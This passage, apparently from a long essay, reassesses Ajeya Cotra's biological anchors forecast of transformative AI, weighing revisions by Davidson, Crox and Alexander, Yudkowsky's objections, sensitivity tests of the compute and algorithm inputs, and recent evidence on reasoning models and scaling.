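He then lowered the requirement based on what AI could already do. He judged that the systems of late 2024 could automate between 1% and 10% of the tasks in AI research, with a central estimate of 2.5%, and estimated their effective compute at about 1e27 FLOP. Davidson's model assumes that going from 1% to 100% automation takes about six orders of magnitude more compute. Starting from 2.5%, this puts full automation at about 2e32 FLOP instead of 1e36. With Davidson's original growth rates, the lower requirement alone moved the date from 2040 to 2032. The two changes together moved it to late 2028. Crox also sketched scenarios by hand, allowing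 for slower growth in spending. Their dates ranged from 2026 to 2035, with a mean of 2030.

Alexander writes that Crox gets artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities, in 2030 when he recalculates Davidson's model with Epoch's numbers. Epoch's numbers alone give late 2034. The dates around 2030 also need a second change, which Alexander leaves out: lowering the compute required for full automation by nearly 4 orders of magnitude. That requirement is a judgment, and changing it accounts for about half of the shift in the model's date. Crox's update therefore does not show that correcting the growth of compute and algorithms is enough to produce today's dates.

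Faster growth moved Davidson's date by less than six years, while it moved the medium-horizon crossing without limits by eleven. Davidson's requirement was higher, and his model also has limits. For example, it assumes that training can never use more than 10% of the world's computing power. Crox also did not assume that chip manufacturing would expand faster.

The lower requirement depends heavily on the 2.5%. Crox supported that figure with tests in which models matched human researchers who had about four hours for a task. But he admitted that the share of research a system can automate is hard to establish empirically, and that a true figure of 0.25% or 15% would change the dates substantially. His figure for current effective compute is also rough, because he inferred the size of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models from their prices. Still, his estimate is based on AI systems that exist,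 and Cotra had nothing comparable in 2020.

The AI Futures Project has since taken a similar route. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says that the original version of its model set the effective compute needed for an automated coder using measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, of how long a coding task AI can complete. An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would keep even if that meant dismissing its human software engineers. Forecasters can check and revise this kind of requirement whenever METR tests a new model, which they can't do with one based on estimates of the brain's computation.

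## Do the results support the method or discredit it?

Researchers can measure spending, chip prices and, more roughly, algorithmic progress, but they can't measure how much compute a transformative model needs until someone builds one. Much of the argument over Cotra's method comes from judging it by only one of these two kinds of input.

### The input that nobody can measure

With Cotra's own growth rates, the forecast date depends more on the compute requirement than on anything else. Her median requirements for the short-horizon and long-horizon anchors are seven orders of magnitude apart, and the largest training run would pass the first in 2035 and the second 27 years later, in 2062. Correcting all the growth rates moves the date for the medium-horizon anchor forward by only 5 to 13 years, depending on whether her limits hold.

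The faster effective compute grows, the less the requirement affects the date. At 2.6-fold growth a year, each extra order of magnitude in the requirement delays the date by about 2.4 years. At the measured 10.8-fold, the delay is just under one year, and the same two medians are only seven years apart. Astral Codex Ten's argument that the differences between horizons matter little compared with algorithmic progress is therefore roughly true at the measured rate but false at the rate Cotra expected. It is also false if her ceilings and spending cap hold, because the medians are then 24 years apart.

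Cotra's median date has not failed yet either. Alexander writes that a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible, and he is probably right. But he bases this on faster growth in compute and on what other forecasters now expect, and both could be compatible with a compute requirement high enough to delay transformative AI for decades.

### Has the lowest anchor failed?

The lifetime anchor is the part of the requirement that training runs have begun to test. *Biological Anchors* (2022), Alexander's first review of the report, calculates that a brain doing 1e15 FLOP/s for the billion seconds of childhood and adolescence does 1e24 FLOP. That is about three times what GPT-3 used, and Alexander remarked that if human-level AI were so easy, somebody should have built it by accident. Cotra's median of 1e28 is ten thousand times higher, which allows for machines learning much less efficiently than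 children. If algorithms have improved threefold a year, Grok 4 passed 1e28 too, after adjusting for that improvement.

This is evidence against the lifetime anchor, and it is stronger the more of the anchor's probability lies below the compute of the largest run. If that run has only just reached the anchor's median, half of the anchor's 5% weight is eliminated. On the measured inputs, about 8% of Cotra's whole distribution lies below the effective compute of 2025. Removing that 8% and scaling up the rest lowers the lifetime anchor's weight from 5% to 2.7% (2.5 ÷ 92) and raises the medium-horizon anchor's from 30% to nearly 33%.

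The new median is the old 54th percentile. Cotra spread 90% of her probability over about 22 orders of magnitude, an average of four percentage points per order of magnitude, with more near the middle. So the median requirement rises by at most one order of magnitude, which moves the date by less than a year at the measured growth rate.

Even that small update may be too large. Assuming 1.6-fold algorithmic progress, Grok 4 fell short of the lifetime anchor's median, and Hobbhahn allowed up to four years between being able to afford a model and deploying it. Developers also trained these models mostly on text, which differs greatly from what a child learns from, so the models' failure to produce transformative AI is stronger evidence against that training method than against all possible methods.

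Alexander goes further and says that METR's tests rule out the anchor with a horizon of seconds, because models can already do most tasks that take people seconds. This conflates two meanings of "horizon". METR uses it for the length of a task, while Cotra uses it for the amount of experience needed to judge a change to the model. Also, no known training run has used close to the median compute she estimated for the short-horizon anchor. If anything, METR's results favour the anchor, because models that learned largely by predicting the next word can now do work that takes people many hours.

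### One bad input, or several?

Alexander argues that the structure was sound and that one badly estimated input made the date wrong. Much of this defence holds up. Cotra assumed that progress would come mainly from more compute, and she treated better algorithms as a multiplier on it. Six years later, people who disagree with her date still mostly use both assumptions.

Up to 2025, the smaller errors did not all go in the same direction as the large one, contrary to what he writes. The model multiplies its inputs, so errors add up on a logarithmic scale. Cotra's spending figure was too high, which offset most of her error on price. If it had been too low by the same amount, her total error, including algorithms, would have been about 2.3–2.7 orders of magnitude instead of about 1.7–2.1.

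Alexander's description fits better after 2025. If recent trends continue, compute and algorithmic efficiency will both grow faster than Cotra forecast, and the gap between actual and forecast effective compute will widen more than a thousandfold in five years.

If four inputs are each off by a factor of 3 in random directions, their product is typically off by a factor of about 9. If all four are off in the same direction, the product is off by a factor of 81. A forecaster who errs slightly towards caution on each input therefore ends up with a very cautious forecast.

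Cotra has described something like this. In March 2023 she told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation whose largest donor was Open Philanthropy, that her reviewers in 2019 and 2020 had doubted whether such a change was at all plausible within a couple of decades, so she had set out to give a legible and "somewhat conservative" argument that enough compute for a brute-force approach might be available by then. This was a sensible way to persuade sceptics, but its conservatism makes it a poor way to estimate a median.

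Some critics suspect a stronger bias. They think social pressure favoured a date around 2050, and that Cotra would have adjusted something else if the algorithms figure had pointed to an earlier date. Alexander doubts this, because Hernandez and Brown's study was almost the only evidence available on algorithms. Cotra had more freedom with the requirement, and changes to it account for most of the ten years she took off her median in 2022. Nobody can test what she would have done with a different algorithms figure.

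Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger, argued that a model this elaborate could depend on one or two loosely estimated inputs. He named Moore's law as the main one and added only in passing that readers should also distrust the algorithms forecast. Alexander thinks he was right in spirit but wrong about Moore's law. That is a little harsh, because cheaper computation contributes about 3.2 orders of magnitude on Cotra's path from 2025 to her median year of 2052, more than spending (2.8) or algorithms (a little over 2 for the medium-horizon anchor). Algorithms did the most, however, to make her published date look wrong.

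### What a sensitivity test would have shown in 2020

A sensitivity test varies one input at a time to see how much the answer changes. Alexander suggests that a formal test might have identified algorithmic progress as a crucial term. The table shows the results of this test for the medium-horizon median of 3e34 FLOP, with Cotra's other inputs unchanged. The first four rates were available to her in 2020.

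| Time for compute needed to halve | Where the rate comes from | Crossing without limits | Crossing with her ceiling and spending cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | slow end of Grace's six areas | 2044 | 2046 |
| 24 months | Cotra's choice for this anchor | 2041 | 2043 |
| 16 months | Hernandez and Brown, image classifiers | 2038 | 2043 |
| 13 months | mixed integer programming | 2036 | 2043 |
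| about 8 months | language models, published in 2024 | 2032 | 2043 |

All the dates are calculated. Under Cotra's limits, every halving time of two years or less gives the same year, because algorithms reach the 1,000-fold improvement she allows before available compute meets the requirement. If she had varied only the rate, she would have concluded that it hardly mattered. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, wrote an imaginary debate with Open Philanthropy in 2021. In Alexander's summary, Open Philanthropy's side makes the same point, that the model isn't very sensitive to that term.

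Cotra would have had to raise the ceiling as well as the rate. Even then, the rates published by 2020 give dates from 2036 to 2044, a spread of eight years, while the choice between a short and a long horizon moves the date by 27 years. In hindsight, Nostalgebraist had a point when he complained that she had spent her time on the wrong things, but a sensitivity test in 2020 would have supported her decision to work mostly on the requirement.

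Alexander ran the spreadsheet in 2022 with a halving time of 1.5 years for algorithms, and the overall median moved from 2052 to about 2065. But he also cut the spending cap to 0.1% of GDP, assumed a slower fall in chip prices and changed the weights on the anchors, so his result doesn't isolate the effect of algorithms.

### Would ranges have helped?

Like Barnett, Hobbhahn objected to the fixed growth inputs. He concluded that the model was overconfident, and Alexander agrees. The criticism of the method is correct, but acting on it might not have changed the forecast much, because Cotra's distribution over the compute requirement was already very wide.

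Without ceilings, the median requirement is about 1e36 FLOP, and 8% of the probability lies below 3e29, the effective compute Cotra's path reaches in 2030. If the distribution is bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, its standard deviation is about 4.6 orders of magnitude. Suppose she had also given effective compute in 2030 a standard deviation of two orders, which is generous for a forecast ten years ahead. If the two uncertainties are independent, the combined standard deviation is √(4.6² + 2²) ≈ 5.0 orders, and by this rough calculation the chance of transformative AI being affordable by 2030 rises from 8% to about 10%. Moving the central path up by two orders, about the size of her error by 2025, would have doubled the chance to 16%.

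Ranges around the wrong central estimate would therefore not have corrected the date. They would have been more useful for the short-term forecasts. Cotra gave no interval for algorithmic progress in 2025, so nobody can now tell whether she thought an error of nearly two orders of magnitude was possible.

### Yudkowsky's case against the anchors

Yudkowsky objected to the method itself, not just its input forecasts. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he pointed out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would forecast AI by asking when a computer could draw 20 watts, because brains and computers use energy in completely different ways. He expected them to use computation just as differently, so knowing how much computation a brain uses would tell a forecaster almost nothing about how much AI would need.

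Karnofsky answered that he would take an analysis based on watts seriously if AI performance had improved systematically with power use and machines had shown insect-like abilities at about an insect's level of power. He thought computation, unlike power, met conditions of this kind. Performance has kept rising with compute since 2020, which supports his choice of measure but gives much less support to estimating the required compute from the brain. Crox and the AI Futures Project both kept effective compute but replaced the biological estimates with judgments about what existing AI can do. On this point, Yudkowsky's criticism has held up better than Cotra's anchors.

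He also argued that a steady halving time cannot represent a change of paradigm. If the compute needed halves every two or three years, researchers limited to techniques from 2017 should have matched GPT-2, a 2019 language model, with only about twice the compute. By the same logic, a program built with 2006 methods should have played professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times the compute of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. He found both conclusions absurd. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues support his point for language models, since the older LSTM design needed far more than twice the compute of a Transformer.

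Paul Christiano, who advised Cotra on the report, gave a similar example from chess. With modern software, a team could have won the 1995 computer championship using about 50 times less compute than the winner did, while the saving from modern hardware would have been far more than 1,000-fold. But no practical amount of extra hardware could have brought the old programs up to the 2015 standard. An algorithmic gain therefore behaves like a fixed multiplier only over a limited range of performance.

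The best reply is Carl Shulman's argument that researchers tend to find new methods once they have enough compute to experiment with them, so progress looks fairly smooth even though no single algorithm could have delivered it. The years since 2020 fit this account reasonably well. Alexander counts only one break in the trends, the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, and does not consider it a new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky had in mind.

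Yudkowsky's remaining argument was historical. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec forecast human-level AI for 2010 by comparing computers with brains. Computers reached his projected power two years early, but human-level AI did not follow. Yudkowsky also cited Platt's law, the joke that every forecast puts strong AI thirty years away, and Cotra's median was 32 years away when she published it. But rerunning her forecast with today's measurements puts the date between 2032 and 2045, or 6 to 19 years away, while Platt's law would still put it in the 2050s.

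He expected AI sooner than Cotra's model implied, because he thought either deep learning would pay off early or researchers would find something better first. If current expectations are right, he was right about the direction, and deep learning did pay off early. He declined to give a probability distribution, so nobody can measure how much better his forecast was.

### Does the model only return its user's intuitions?

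More recently, Yudkowsky challenged Kokotajlo's claim to have built on Cotra's work. Kokotajlo's version of the spreadsheet gave about 2030. If the same method could produce 2030 or 2050 equally well, Yudkowsky asked, why not admit that the intuition comes first and the forecaster then looks for parameters that fit it? Kokotajlo replied that he thought playing with the model had shifted his intuitions, though he found it hard to be sure of the cause. He readily agreed that people in general fit models to their intuitions.

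Some strong evidence supports Yudkowsky. Cotra's spreadsheet has given median forecasts from about 2030 to about 2090, depending on who filled it in. Kokotajlo has defended this flexibility, arguing that someone who thinks data is the real bottleneck can raise the compute requirement to reflect that. Events cannot refute a framework that can be adjusted to fit any opinion.

Still, a forecaster using a spreadsheet has to state which opinion produced the date. Kokotajlo's date depends on a far lower compute requirement than Cotra's, which people can dispute directly. The superforecasters' date of 2090 depended on very slow growth in spending, and spending has already grown faster than they forecast. Neither assumption would have been visible if the forecasters had given only intuitive dates. Kokotajlo has the better case on this narrower question, but it supports the model more as a way to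 organise a disagreement than as a source of dates.

### What Cotra thinks she got wrong

Cotra's later comments are mostly about the compute requirement. In the 2023 interview she said that the success of recent models was evidence for comparing training with human learning, the low end of her range, though she still leaned slightly towards comparing it with evolution. The genome anchor assumes an approach in which a compact set of instructions grows into a brain that then learns for itself. She had thought this approach less likely than the alternatives in 2020, and by 2023 she thought it even less likely.

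In *AI Timelines*, a written debate with Kokotajlo and others from November 2023, Cotra now thought the right question was how many more jumps the size of GPT-N to GPT-N.5 it would take to reach transformative AI. She had come to see language models trained on short tasks, plus a lot of tinkering, as the default route rather than one of several possibilities, and called this the biggest adjustment in her updated forecast.

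In Kokotajlo's version, a developer trains on 100 trillion examples of predicting the next moment, each about a second long. He guessed that adding 100 million examples of tasks lasting a million seconds, or about twelve days, would be enough to give the model long-term competence. Each part takes 1e14 seconds of subjective time. Making all 100 trillion examples twelve days long would take 1e20 seconds, 500,000 times the total for his mixture. Compute rises in proportion to that time in Cotra's formula, so one unproven guess about training lowers the compute estimate by nearly six orders of magnitude.

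Cotra named a small group whose views in 2020 had been more correct than hers, both about how people would build transformative AI and about how fast things would move. The group included Kokotajlo, Christiano, Karnofsky, Shulman, Amodei and Danny Hernandez. Her forecast had assumed slower algorithmic progress than Hernandez had measured. But she did not think she had been too conservative about everything. In 2020 she had expected language models to lead to more powerful products by 2023 than they did, and she thought Kokotajlo underestimated how long it takes to make things work in practice.

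At that point her median for AI that could do 99% of fully remote jobs was 13 years away, compared with 4 for Kokotajlo and 40 for Ege Erdil of Epoch AI. In an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in October 2025, she said AI that beats the best human experts at any remote task would probably arrive in the early 2030s.

### Does compute still track capability?

Erdil's 40-year estimate came mainly from doubt about the method. He gave a 50% chance that in thirty years he would look back and find that a model like Davidson's had captured most of what mattered. He said that if he were certain of such a model, he would probably agree with Cotra's date. If the model was wrong in an important way, he saw no other clear path to AGI and expected it to take much longer.

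His doubt has more force now that developers get much of their progress from reinforcement learning and from letting models compute for longer before they answer. Cotra's model counts the cost of training but not the cost of answering. Wiblin writes in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that scores on Epoch AI's index of about 40 benchmarks have risen two to three times faster since reasoning models arrived in September 2024. Epoch itself estimates that they have risen about 90% faster since April 2024. Growth in training compute did not speed up to match, so something other than the size of the training run must explain part of the gain.

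The computing that AI systems use to produce answers is less of a problem for the biological anchors model than it first seemed. In January 2026 Wiblin argued that it might account for more than half of the previous year's gains, and that AI was on its way to costing more than the people it replaced. He has since partly withdrawn these claims. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, analysed METR's tasks and found that a successful AI attempt still cost around 3% of what it would cost to pay a person, even as the tasks grew. AI systems write much longer chains of reasoning mainly because they now take on much bigger jobs.

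A company could therefore spend about 30 times more on each answer before a person became cheaper. Wiblin doubts that this extra compute is worth as much as an equal multiple of training compute. Even if it were, the result would be a one-off gain of 1.5 orders of magnitude, which at the measured growth rate brings the date forward by about a year and a half. Cotra's framework can account for this by lowering the compute requirement.

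Training size also still appears to matter. Anthropic's Mythos model is rumoured to have about five times as many parameters as the company's previous generation. With its arrival, Anthropic's own capability index rose by about six months' worth of progress in three months. Over the next two months, as Anthropic improved the same model, the pace fell back to the old trend. Two data points are weak evidence, but they fit what a believer in scaling would expect.

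Reinforcement learning is the harder case. It works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and Wiblin found no public evidence on how far these skills carry over to work where success is hard to define or takes months to show. In a simulated vending-machine business, the best models now make about $10,000, up from $1,000 a year earlier, but the designers think a good human player could make more than $60,000. An AI given a real café to run in Stockholm hired two baristas and found an electricity supplier, but it ran the bank balance down from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months.

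If the skills carry over well, a single number for effective compute still describes how close AI is to transforming the economy. If they don't, a model could meet Cotra's requirement on coding tests and still fall far short of it in most other work. Christiano wrote in March 2026 that forecasters no longer had strong quantitative indicators that transformative AI wasn't coming soon, and were "flying blind".
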